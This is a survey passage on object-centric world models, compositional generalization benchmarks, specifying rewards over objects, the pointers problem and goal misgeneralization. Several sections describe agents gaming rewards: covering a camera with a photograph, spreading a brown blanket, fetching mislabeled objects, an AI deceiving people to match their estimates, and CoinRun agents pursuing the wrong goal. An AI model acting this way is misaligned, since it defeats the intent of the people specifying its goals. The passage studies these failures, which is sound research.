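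The agents that only had to keep notes could still write and run temporary Python programs, so the experiment tests whether maintaining a permanent program helps, not whether agents can do without code. It does show that agents can play well without a permanent program. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with notes completed every level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, although the model came out after the public games and its training data may have included them.

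Notes can also help an agent write better code. When Courtis and colleagues removed OPINE-World's written notes in tests on five games, the agent needed more actions, rewrites and tokens per level. Comments in the code partly compensated for the missing notes. The notes had recorded rejected explanations and open questions, which are hard to store in a program that must give one definite prediction.

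Astra's scores suggest that neither notes nor code contain everything an agent uses. Keeping the hidden reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6% with maximum reasoning effort, and from 17.5% to 98.0% with low effort. The hidden reasoning may contain more detail of the same kind, or it may contain rules and aims that Astra never wrote down. In either case, someone who read only the notes would miss information that improves its play. A more direct test would change one rule in the notes or code and check whether the agent's actions change to match.

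## Tests of compositional generalization

A model may predict a new scene correctly because it has learned reusable rules, or because the scene is similar enough to one it memorized. To tell the two apart, researchers control which combinations a model sees in training. Zhao and colleagues also define precisely how a prediction should change when one object replaces another.

### Replacing one object with another

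The definition starts with a library of N objects, of which each scene contains K. A permutation σ exchanges objects in the library, for example by swapping the red crate with the green one. Applied to a state, σ puts the green crate where the red one was. Applied to an action, it turns a push on the red crate into the matching push on the green one. A learned model T̂ generalizes perfectly over the library if, for every state s, action a, next state s′ and permutation σ,

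T̂(s′ | s, a) = T̂(σs′ | σs, σa)

This property is called equivariance. The average difference between the two sides is the model's equivariance error.

Suppose a red crate is in column 4, a blue crate is in column 8, and the agent pushes the red crate east. The model gives a probability of 0.9 that the red crate moves to column 5 and the blue crate stays put. If a green crate replaces the red one and the agent pushes it east, the model should again give 0.9 for the same movement. If it gives 0.6, the error for this replacement is 0.3.

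When one object replaces another, the matching action may have a different name. In Rush Hour, one of Zhao and colleagues' test environments, cars move relative to the direction they face. For a car facing south, "right" means west. If a car facing east replaces it, the matching action is "backward", which also means west.

A low equivariance error is not enough, because a model that predicts that nothing ever moves has an error of zero. The definition also assumes that every object in the library follows the same rules. If the green crate is glued to the floor, an accurate model should change its prediction when the crate is swapped with an object that can move, but the definition would count that change as an error. If the library has several types of object, σ would have to exchange only objects of the same type. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers one type and a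 fixed number of objects per scene.

### When generalization is guaranteed

Suppose the real environment, T, has this symmetry too, and the model is equivariant and correct in a training scene. Then in the scene with the replaced object,

T̂(σs′ | σs, σa) = T̂(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) = T(σs′ | σs, σa)

The first equality holds because the model is equivariant, the second because it is correct in training, and the third because the environment is symmetric. The model is therefore also correct in a scene it was not trained on.

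Designers can build in equivariance by giving the network one slot for each object in the library and using the same functions for all slots. This takes a lot of computation when the library is large. With 30 objects in the library, a graph network passes 870 messages per step, even if only five objects are present. Zhao and colleagues prove that one slot for each object present is enough if the network treats all slots alike and consistently matches each object, and the actions that control it, to a slot.

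This guarantee is compatible with Ejaz and Bareinboim's theorem that training scenes may not determine the true rule. In their traffic example, the false rule about "an odd number of signals" is equivariant because it treats all signals alike. It fails when a car has more controlling signals than in training, but Zhao and colleagues' guarantee covers replaced objects, not additional ones. For larger numbers of objects, *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent by Haramati and colleagues (2024), who supported its generalization with experiments and theory.

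### HOWM and Object Library

Zhao and colleagues put the cheaper method into practice in 2022 with the Homomorphic Object-oriented World Model, or HOWM. Its input includes a list of commands, one for each object in the library, always in the same order. The slots have no fixed order, so the model has to work out which command controls which slot. It makes a prediction in three stages:

1. Slot attention finds the objects in the image.
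2. A second attention module matches commands to slots. It learns to do this from observed transitions.
3. A graph network predicts the next slots.

During training, HOWM also uses these matches to line up the slots from consecutive frames.

The researchers tested HOWM in Object Library, which consists of two simple two-dimensional environments, Rush Hour and Basic Shapes. In Basic Shapes, all objects move in the same four compass directions. Each scene had five objects, and the test scenes contained combinations absent from training. To score a prediction, the researchers ranked candidate states by how closely they matched it. The prediction scored 1 if the true state ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. The table shows average scores, as percentages, for predictions five steps ahead in Basic Shapes.

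| Objects in library | Possible scenes | C-SWM, one slot per library object | C-SWM, five slots | HOWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 92.3 |
| 10 | 252 | 99.9 | 43.7 | 84.2 |
| 20 | 15,504 | 99.9 | 32.2 | 75.1 |
| 30 | 142,506 | out of memory | 29.4 | 81.8 |

The top row doesn't test new combinations, because five objects allow only one set of five. In the other rows, C-SWM with five slots scored 100% on its training scenes but far less on new ones, because it had memorized which command went with which slot in each scene. HOWM generalized much better. It scored at least 98.5% when predicting one step ahead, so most of its errors built up over several steps. In Rush Hour, its five-step score was only 63.2% with ten cars and 65.3% with twenty.

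The large C-SWM was the most accurate model wherever it fitted within the researchers' 10 GB memory limit. HOWM's advantage was that it needed less memory. With 20 objects, it used 3.7 GB, compared with 8.1 GB for the large C-SWM. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether an agent could plan with HOWM.

### Choosing what to hold out

Zhao and colleagues follow two rules when they divide scenes between training and testing. No combination may appear in both sets, and each object should be about equally common in both, which also means that training must include every object. The same rules apply to combinations of attributes. With three shapes and three colours there are nine pairs, and a designer might train on seven and test on two, as in the Generalization Arena:

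| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | train | train | train |
| Barrel | train | **test** | train |
| Ball | train | train | **test** |

Every shape and every colour appears in at least two training pairs. If the test pairs were the blue barrel and the green barrel instead, all the barrels in training would be red, and the model could not learn which properties belong to barrels in general and which only to red ones. Of the 36 ways to choose two test pairs, 18 leave a shape or colour with only one training pair.

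Two test pairs provide very little evidence. If they are a random sample of the new combinations a model might encounter, a model that can handle only half of such combinations has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of passing both tests, and one that can handle 22% has about a 5% chance. Ruling out a success rate below 95% with the same confidence would require the model to pass 59 new pairs without a failure. Running a thousand episodes with the blue barrel only measures performance on that one pair more precisely. Researchers can rotate the test pairs and retrain the model each time, but this still covers only three shapes and three colours.

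Both attributes must also affect the answer. If colour has no effect on how things move, a model that ignores colour will pass the test without combining the two attributes.

A low score on new combinations is hard to interpret without three other results:

- The model's score on new scenes with familiar combinations shows whether it has learned the task at all.
- The score of a model trained directly on the new combinations shows whether they can be learned.
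- The score of a rival model with the same data and computing power shows whether the structure of the model made the difference.

### Benchmarks and what they change

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar games, but other benchmarks start from a familiar environment and change part of it. CompoSuite gives simulated robot arms new combinations of familiar task components. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) simulates a three-fingered robot that builds shapes from blocks. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduces gSCAN, in which a program follows written instructions in a grid world. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters classic Atari games by changing values in the games' memory.

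| Benchmark | Example from training | Example from testing | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Library | cars A and B; cars B and C | cars A and C | set of objects |
| CompoSuite | one arm without a wall; other arms with a wall | that arm with the wall | combination of task components |
| CausalWorld | light blocks | heavier blocks | values outside the training range |
| gSCAN | pull a heavy square; push a heavy circle | push a heavy square | combination of verb and object |
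| HackAtari | cars at different speeds | cars at the same speed | colours, layouts or rules |

CausalWorld's standard test ranges mostly measure extrapolation. If a model trained only with light blocks fails with heavy ones, this doesn't show that it can't recombine familiar properties, because heavy weight is new to it. Researchers can also use CausalWorld to test composition, for example by training a model with small heavy blocks and large light ones, then testing it with small light ones.

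### Robots with interchangeable parts

CompoSuite's 256 tasks are all the combinations of four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives, such as pushing an object or placing it on a shelf (*Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, 2025). The components affect how the arm does a task. For example, it has to grip a plate by its edge and a dumbbell by its bar.

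*A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) trains on 240 of these 256 tasks and holds out the 16 in which the Panda arm faces a wall in front of the object. The Panda arm and the wall each appear in 48 training tasks, but never together. All 16 test tasks use this one pairing, so they are weaker evidence of compositional generalization than 16 unrelated combinations would be. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides recorded data for all 256 tasks and reports that agents trained on such recordings made relatively poor use of the components the tasks share.

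In CausalWorld, Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 model-free agents. Those trained on a single pushing task could handle new starting positions for the block but not new goal positions. Varying the goal during training solved that problem. When every property varied at once, the agents learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. None of the methods learned to stack two blocks.

An agent that can't solve a new combination immediately may still learn it faster by reusing what it knows. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sequences of robot tasks. In one sequence, a robot arm learns to move a cube, then to open a drawer, and finally to open the drawer and put the cube inside. The benchmark measures how much faster the agent learns the last task than it would from scratch, and how much it forgets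 about the earlier ones.

Zhou and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with PWM, a similar but modular model. For each new task, PWM adds three small prediction networks and freezes the old ones. Both models used an image encoder pretrained on demonstrations of every task. On forgetting, where lower is better, PWM scored 3.85 and TD-MPC2 scored 34.97. On faster learning, where higher is better, PWM scored 36.18 and TD-MPC2 scored 38.11. The modules therefore reduced forgetting but did not make old knowledge more reusable. Without the pretrained encoder, PWM did no better than TD-MPC2 on either measure. Zhou and colleagues did not match the models' size or computing power, and PWM grew with every task.

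A more direct test of reuse switched off PWM's newest networks after it had learned the last task. In a sequence of tasks that involved moving cubes between coloured bins, the older networks alone kept almost the full score, while the newest networks alone did poorly.

### Instructions in a grid world

gSCAN pairs an instruction such as "walk to the small red circle" with a grid of objects, and the program must produce the whole sequence of actions. It learns from correct examples instead of rewards. Ruis and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on more than 300,000 examples and tested several kinds of novelty separately. The table shows how often the network's sequence was exactly right, averaged over three runs.

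| What is new in the test | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the positions of objects | 97.7 |
| A red square as the target, after appearing only in the background | 23.5 |
| A target to the south-west | 0.0 |
| "Small" for a circle that "small" never described in training | 35.0 |
| Pushing a heavy square, after only pulling it | 92.5 |
| Pulling "while spinning", after learning each separately | 22.7 |
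| Longer action sequences (separate training set) | 2.1 |

The network did well at pushing heavy squares, a test that involves something close to an object type. Objects of the two largest sizes are heavy and need two pushes to move one cell. The network had previously pulled heavy squares and pushed other heavy shapes, and it combined the two correctly. When the target was to the south-west, it usually walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. It ended in the correct row or column 63% of the time, so counting only perfect sequences understates what it learned.

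Results can also vary greatly between runs. In another test, the network had to find yellow squares that training instructions had never described as yellow. Across three runs, it averaged 55.0%, with a standard deviation of 39.4 points.

Ruis and colleagues thought progress would require new neural architectures. A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues found in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021) that a general-purpose transformer did well on most of the tests and beat more specialized methods. The early failures therefore did not show that a network needs built-in rules to combine words and objects. Ruis and colleagues also report that agents in BabyAI, an earlier grid world with written instructions, generalized poorly on tasks built from simpler ones and needed many demonstrations.

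### Simplified Atari games

The first version of HackAtari contained 50 variations of 16 games. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original games and tested them on the variations without further training. They also trained separate agents directly on the variations and asked a few people to play both the originals and the variations.

| Variation | PPO, original game | PPO, variation | PPO trained on the variation | People, original game | People, variation |
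|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing with one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Freeway with all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man in a different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo without enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Agents trained on the new maze scored almost as well as agents on the original one, so the original agent's low score on the new maze is a failure to transfer, not a sign that the maze was too hard. The Kangaroo result is harder to interpret. The player has to climb to a young kangaroo, but can also score by punching monkeys. When the monkeys were removed, the original agent scored 0, but so did the agent trained without them, which never learned to reach the young kangaroo. The original agent's zero could therefore come from a lack of exploration or from poor generalization.

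Blüml, Tatai and colleagues expanded the test to more agents, games and people in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They chose 15 variations that they expected to be no harder than the original games. Non-expert players practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. All the agents had trained on 200 million frames. People's scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA did best of the pixel-based agents on the variations, but still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. People always played the variation last, so extra practice may explain part of their improvement.

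An agent can still play well after a large drop in score. Over a wider set of variations, IMPALA's average score remained above that of expert human players. A lower score shows that the agent depended on something in the original game, but not what it was. In Pong, for example, agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels. Changing colours had very little effect on these agents, but most changes to the rules of play still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, were the most robust. Their performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

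Object lists therefore help, but they do not make a policy adaptable. None of these agents planned with a world model, unlike the schema networks that transferred to altered versions of Breakout. The results do not show how well agents that plan with object-based models would do on the same variations.

### Object-centric and dense image encoders

Kapl and colleagues tested whether dividing an image into objects helps models handle new combinations of object properties. They used computer-drawn scenes in the style of three image collections, CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C. CLEVRTex has 192 possible objects, each a combination of shape, size and material. They held out 20% of these, about 38, for testing. The easy, medium and hard versions of the training set used 80%, 40% and 20% of the possible objects. For Super-CLEVR, where those percentages made the task too easy, they used 10%, 5%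 and 1%.

A transformer then answered questions about the images. In one condition, it received a dense description of each image, meaning one vector for each of the 256 patches. These vectors came from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. In the other condition, slot attention first condensed the vectors into seven slots. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about images of held-out objects, with the dense encoder's score first.

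| Images | Transformer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | small | 69.5 / 76.5 | 58.8 / 71.1 | 50.0 / 55.6 |
| CLEVRTex | large | 85.4 / 82.5 | 70.3 / 73.3 | 55.4 / 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR | small | 60.9 / 60.6 | 57.0 / 58.6 | 49.7 / 50.9 |
| Super-CLEVR | large | 68.1 / 64.6 | 63.0 / 60.8 | 51.7 / 52.1 |
| MOVi-C | small | 57.5 / 58.5 | 53.6 / 54.7 | 51.4 / 53.0 |
| MOVi-C | large | 60.0 / 59.2 | 56.0 / 55.6 | 54.0 / 54.0 |

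With the small transformer, slots outperformed the dense encoder in eight of the nine cases, by up to 12.3 points. With the large one, the dense encoder did better in all three easy cases, and the two were nearly tied in the hard cases. The small-transformer results are the main support for Kapl and colleagues' claim that object-centric encoders are superior in harder settings.

Slots also did better with little data or computation. On the easy version of MOVi-C, the dense encoder overtook the slots only with the large transformer and all 40,000 training images. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, it needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best score, and ended 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much. These figures count only the computation for the question-answering transformer and exclude training the slot encoder, which Kapl and colleagues did separately for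 each training set.

Condensing the dense description into seven vectors with a learned attention layer gave worse results than slots in almost every case, so the advantage of slots was not just that there were fewer of them. The variety of training objects mattered more than the number of images. Almost every model did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium set.

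When Kapl and colleagues gave the transformer the true properties of every object, it answered almost perfectly on the easy version of CLEVRTex but failed to reach 80% on the hard version. Better vision alone would not solve the hard cases, because the transformer itself had trouble with new combinations.

The benchmark tests visual question answering on still images. The model does not choose actions or predict their effects, so an encoder that helps it name the material of an unfamiliar object may not improve predictions of how that object moves when pushed.

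## Defining a goal over objects and types

In most of the experiments so far, the environment supplied the reward and the agent had to learn what earned it. A designer who wants a robot to do a particular job has to write a reward, and an object-based model lets the designer write it in terms of crates, rooms and passengers instead of pixels. Whether the resulting goal is about real crates depends on how the model decides what a crate is.

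### Rewards from images and rewards from objects

Suppose a camera films a loading bay and the designer wants crates in the bay. A reward defined on the image could be 1 if at least a third of the bay's pixels are brown. A reward defined on the model's objects could be 1 if some object of type "crate" is inside the bay.

| Event | Reward from the image | Reward from the model's objects |
|---|---|---|
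| A robot pushes a brown crate into the bay | 1 | 1 |
| A robot pushes a blue crate into the bay | 0 | 1 |
| A screen hides a brown crate in the bay | 0 | 1, if the model remembers the crate |
| A robot spreads a brown blanket in the bay | 1 | 0, unless the model takes the blanket for a crate |
| A photograph of a full bay covers the lens | 1 | 1, if the model takes the photograph for the bay |

The object reward fails only when the model is wrong about the objects, but the image reward fails even if the agent predicts perfectly. For example, a planning agent can correctly predict that a blanket will turn the bay brown, and so choose the blanket.

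It also matters when the agent computes the object reward. If it uses its current model to predict the effect of covering the lens, it predicts that no crate will move, so the plan gets no reward. If training instead bases the reward on what the model infers from later images, an agent that learns by trial and error can discover that covering the lens with the photograph produces reward.

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) introduces StateFactory, which uses a language model to turn each observation into objects with attributes. The reward is the similarity in meaning between this description and a description of the goal. StateFactory's error, measured as distance from the correct reward, was 60% lower than that of a trained reward model but only 8% lower than that of a language model asked to judge progress directly, so most of that accuracy was available without an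 explicit list of objects. Compared with agents that reacted without planning, agents that planned with StateFactory's rewards had success rates 21.64% higher on the household tasks of AlfWorld and 12.40% higher on ScienceWorld.

### Relations as goal conditions

DOORMAX uses relations such as "touches" to predict what an action will do. A designer can use the same relations to state what an agent should achieve. MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, define the task of taking an object to a room as

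R(s, a, s′) = 1 if blockInRoom(?o, ?r) is true in s′, and 0 otherwise

Here ?o can be any movable object and ?r any room, so the reward is a template. In the example home, which has two chairs and three rooms, the template has 2 × 3 = 6 groundings. The command "take the yellow chair to the red room" adds the conditions isYellow(?o) and isRed(?r), which leave one grounding. "Take the chair to the red room" would leave two, one for each chair.

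The descriptions matter because object names change between homes. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization*, compare a goal that names room1 with one that specifies the blue room. If room1 is green in the next home, the first goal sends the block to the wrong place. A separate component, a lookup table in their experiments, finds the object that fits each description. They note that a home with several chairs might need something more complex.

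### Turning commands into rewards

Earlier systems often translated a command into a sequence of actions, which can fail when someone moves the furniture. *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman et al., 2015) instead translated commands into reward functions and used a planner to find the actions. The learned translations worked in new environments and on a robot with a different set of actions.

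In the 2014 system that used blockInRoom, a person taught the agent by rewarding and punishing it. The agent starts with a probability for each possible task, based on the words of the command. It follows the plan for the most likely task and updates the probabilities after each reaction from the trainer:

Pr(task | feedback) ∝ Pr(task) × Pr(feedback | action, task)

In the main experiment, the agent assumed that the trainer reacts to 30% of actions and misjudges 10% of those. A reward then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 after a correct action and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 after an incorrect one. Suppose the agent thinks the trainer is equally likely to mean the yellow chair or the blue chair. If it earns a reward for a step that is correct only for the yellow chair, the probability of the yellow chair rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.03) = 0.9. If the rewarded step is correct for both chairs, the probability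 stays at 0.5.

One of the researchers trained the agent with seven commands. It then correctly interpreted five test commands in a home with a purple chair and a blue bag, two combinations it had never seen. This is a weak test of whether it could pick out the right object. The agent never had to choose between movable objects in training, because no scene contained more than one. In the test, it could tell the chair from the bag by understanding either "purple" or "chair".

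In *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, Williams, Gopalan and colleagues handle more complex descriptions, such as "the room that the block is in". Their system learns from commands paired with scenes from before and after the task. It accepts a goal condition only if the condition is false in every "before" scene and true in every "after" scene.

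To collect commands, the researchers showed online workers three such pairs, with the same task in different layouts, and asked for one command that fitted all three. They later removed 174 of the 2,211 commands, some because they were vague and others because they fitted only the first pair, which suggests that people, too, can mistake a feature of one scene for the goal. On the remaining commands, which covered 23 tasks, the system reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

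### Goals as programs

Some goals depend on more than the latest state and action. Suppose a robot puts away one crate at each of two stops, in a left or a right bay, and the designer wants both crates on the same side. If the state records only which stop the robot is at, the designer can only assign a reward to each choice, L₁ or R₁ at the first stop and L₂ or R₂ at the second, with any discount included. For matching sides to score higher, both L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ would have to be larger than L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible because the two acceptable totals add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones. If the state also records where the first crate is, the designer can reward the relation "on the same side".

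Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, discuss a general proof that rewards of this restricted kind cannot express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They separate the form of a goal from its meaning, which they identify with the behaviour it favours. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. They also point out that combining two goals differs from combining the behaviours that achieve them. For example, averaging the best routes to Ana and to Ben may produce a poor route for collecting both.

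A program can refer to earlier events as well as to objects. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent games for a simulated child's bedroom, then translated 98 of the games by hand into a small programming language in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*. Each program reads a record of what the player did and returns a score. In one game, the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. This game can't be scored from final positions alone, because they don't show where the player stood earlier.

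The programs reuse many parts, such as throwing a ball so that it lands in a bin. If differences between individual objects are ignored, the five most common structures account for 47.5% of occurrences, while half of the 126 structures appear only once. Object types and relations, combined with words for order in time, can therefore express many goals that people come up with, although translating them into programs may have lost some details.

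Language models can now write such programs. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), language models turn goals such as "make the red ball collide with the green object" into combinations of true-or-false tests on a simulation. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model identifies the goal states in recorded behaviour and writes a reward function that should reproduce the behaviour. GRACE instructs the model to write code that also works for other positions and orientations, which discourages goals tied to one set of coordinates.

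OPINE-World, the agent that Courtis and colleagues built for the ARC-AGI-3 games, has to guess the goal. It writes its guess as a condition on the objects it has identified, for example that every answer cell has its required colour. It keeps this condition as long as the observed rewards match it, and revises it when they don't. The goal and the object types used to define it are therefore both hypotheses.

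*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that a reward program can be precise and still misaligned if the available variables omit an important part of the task. For example, if a model records only the crates' positions, a program based on it will give full reward for a correctly placed crate even if the glasses inside are broken.

### Instance, type and role

A goal can be about one object instance, wherever it goes, or about every member of a type. It can also be about a role, meaning whichever object fits a description at a certain time.

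The Taxi world, in which a taxi takes passengers to their destinations, shows how hard these are to tell apart. In the version used by Hershkowitz and colleagues, the task ends when every passenger has arrived, which is a goal about a type. Suppose instead that the designer has one of these goals in mind:

- Instance: deliver Ana.
- Type: deliver every passenger.
- Role: deliver whoever stands at location Y when the episode starts.

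Under each goal, the agent receives 1 when it succeeds and the same small penalty for every step. In training, Ana is always the only passenger and always starts at Y, although her destination varies. The three goals, that Ana arrives, that every passenger arrives and that whoever started at Y arrives, are therefore always met at the same time. Any sequence of actions earns the same reward under all three, so the agent could not tell them apart however many training episodes it had.

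New scenes can. The table shows the reward for success, leaving out the cost of the steps.

| Test scene | Passengers delivered | "Ana" | "Every passenger" | "Whoever started at Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone, at R | Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben alone, at Y | Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana at R, Ben at Y | Ana only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana at R, Ben at Y | Ben only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana at R, Ben at Y | both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

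In the scene with both passengers, the three goals lead to different behavior. Because each step reduces the reward, a competent agent delivers only Ana under the instance goal, only Ben under the role goal, and both under the type goal.

The role goal also needs to fix the time at which someone must be at Y. If it covered anyone who stood there at any point, and the taxi could set passengers down anywhere, the agent could satisfy the goal with Ana even if she started at R. It could drive her to Y, let her out, pick her up again and then deliver her. Williams and colleagues' system avoids this by working out which object a phrase with "the" refers to in the scene where the person gives the command. The goal then stays tied to that object, even if it no longer fits the description.

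### What reward data can identify

Reward data determine the reward function only for the transitions that the agent experienced, so they cannot be used to tell apart two goals that assign the same rewards to all of those transitions, even if the goals differ elsewhere. Ejaz and Bareinboim's traffic example showed the same problem with rules of movement.

More varied training leaves fewer possible goals. A single episode with Ana at R and Ben at Y can rule out two of the three Taxi goals, depending on which deliveries earn the reward. But other goals would remain, such as delivering everyone except a passenger called Cem, who has not appeared yet. A learner that prefers simple goals may reject this one, but "deliver Ana" and "deliver every passenger" are both simple.

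This uncertainty affects an agent that has to learn from reward values. A planner given the formula "for every passenger p, delivered(p)" can already score a scene with Ben in it. Trained policies usually receive only the values, and experiments on goal misgeneralization show that they can learn the wrong goal.

### The pointers problem

In the Taxi example, the designer and the agent use the same list of objects. Usually nobody has such a list for the things people care about. John Wentworth calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem, a term he borrowed from Abram Demski.

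Wentworth represents a person as an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | do(action)], where X stands for all the variables in the person's world model. Most of these variables are latent. People receive light and sound, but they care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, and they want others to actually be happy, not just look happy. The problem is to define what it means for variables in the world, or in an AI system's model, to correspond to those in the person's model, and to find the ones that do.

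Sometimes nothing in an AI system's world model corresponds to the objects in a person's goal. A person may want ghosts to be happy, for example. A system that adopts the person's model will make poor predictions, and one with a more accurate model will have no variable for ghosts. Trees are a more hopeful case because examining one tree helps to predict what the next will be like, which gives even a very different mind a reason to represent them.

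In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible futures and asks for a ranking. The person ranks futures with visible mass graves low but overlooks killings that do not appear in the pictures. The system infers that killings are acceptable if they stay out of the news. Like the brown blanket, a future with hidden killings scores well because the score depends on what is visible.

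A person's behaviour alone cannot show whether they care about a hidden fact or about the evidence for it. For any utility function over latent variables, we can construct another that depends only on observations and actions, by assigning to each set of observations and actions the average utility the person would expect given them. Both functions lead to exactly the same choices.

One reader objected that an advanced AI system will know what English words mean, so people can point to the right variables by describing them. Making the system care about those variables would then be a separate problem. Wentworth replied that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the system, someone still has to identify it well enough to build a training signal around it. Another reader doubted that the system's concepts would match people's. For example, its idea of a fusion power generator might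 leave out safety features that people take for granted.

A later commenter thought that language models had largely solved the problem, since a robot asked to pass the butter does so. This is good evidence that such models share many everyday concepts with people, but weaker evidence about cases where something that only looks right would earn the same reward.

Demski separates several problems that the discussion had mixed together. People cannot examine an entire future, so it is unclear how they would judge it on reflection. Their behaviour does not fully determine their values. A system that tries to satisfy people may also change what they want. Finally, two models can divide up the world differently, which is the problem closest to Wentworth's.

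Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition but many psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI system might model every symptom and the links between them, and so treat depression better than people can, without having a variable for depression. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between people's model and the system's. Demski doubts that a good one always exists and proposes that the system use models that people believe track what they care about. For example, a patient can reasonably trust a psychiatrist's estimate of how depressed they are more than their own. The system should not aim to match people's own estimates, because it could do that by deceiving them.

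### What counts as an instance

A typed model makes part of defining a goal easier, because the designer can choose from its named variables when specifying what the goal refers to. Types learned from behaviour also group objects that are similar in useful ways, such as trees, so other good predictive models may learn the same groups. The goal can be a short formula that people can read and test on invented scenes.

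The formula is short because another part of the system decides which objects are crates or passengers. "Deliver every passenger" does not specify whether a dog or a shop-window dummy counts as a passenger. In the systems of MacGlashan and Williams, people supplied the object classes and wrote the tests for properties such as "yellow" and "chair", so much of the work of matching words to objects was done before the agent received a command. AXIOM infers types from images, but after a colour change it assigned the bomber to the player's type. A goal might also refer to happiness or depression, which may not be types of object.

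Pursuing a goal can also make small recognition errors much more important. Suppose a model labels 99% of objects correctly. A warehouse bay has room for ten crates, and the real crates are at the far end of the warehouse. Near the bay are 1,000 other objects, ten of which the model mislabels as crates. An agent whose goal is to fill the bay with crates quickly will fetch those ten, and the model will then classify the bay as full of crates when it contains none.

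Because recognition is separate from the formula, designers can test it on its own. A random sample of 100 objects would contain about one error on average, which would make the model look reliable. To find the fault, designers would have to check the objects the agent chose.

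## Finding out which objects a trained agent pursues

Designers can read an agent's goal if they wrote it as a formula, but an agent trained only on reward values has no such formula, so people have to infer its goal from its behaviour or internal workings. In the best-known experiments on this problem, researchers trained agents to reach an object, then moved it and watched where the agents went.

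### The coin and the cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep RL agents. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so moving right earned the same reward as pursuing the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

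Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Even without this, the agent picked up the coin somewhat more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it did not ignore the coin completely.

Three other tests had similar outcomes:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
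| A yellow line at a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The stand-in did not have to match the reward perfectly. When the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

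Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun agent's critic, which estimates the return, and its actor, which chooses the actions, had learned different stand-ins for the intended goal. The critic gave much higher values at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before it, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Examining only the critic would therefore have misidentified what the agent was pursuing.

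### Wrong goal or poor skills?

A low score in a new environment may only mean that the agent has lost its way. To separate this from a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's route τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

One explanation of an agent's route is that the agent is trying to maximize some reward function R. A second is that it is following a fixed policy d with no aim. In both, η is the prior probability. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its true reward is low and the first explanation is more probable.

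In a small grid world, the calculated probability that a route was goal-directed was 0.9999 for a route to the goal's former location and 0.07 for a route that got stuck. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it covers only a list of candidate goals. Every candidate here was a grid square, so no route could have shown that the agent was looking for a kind of object.

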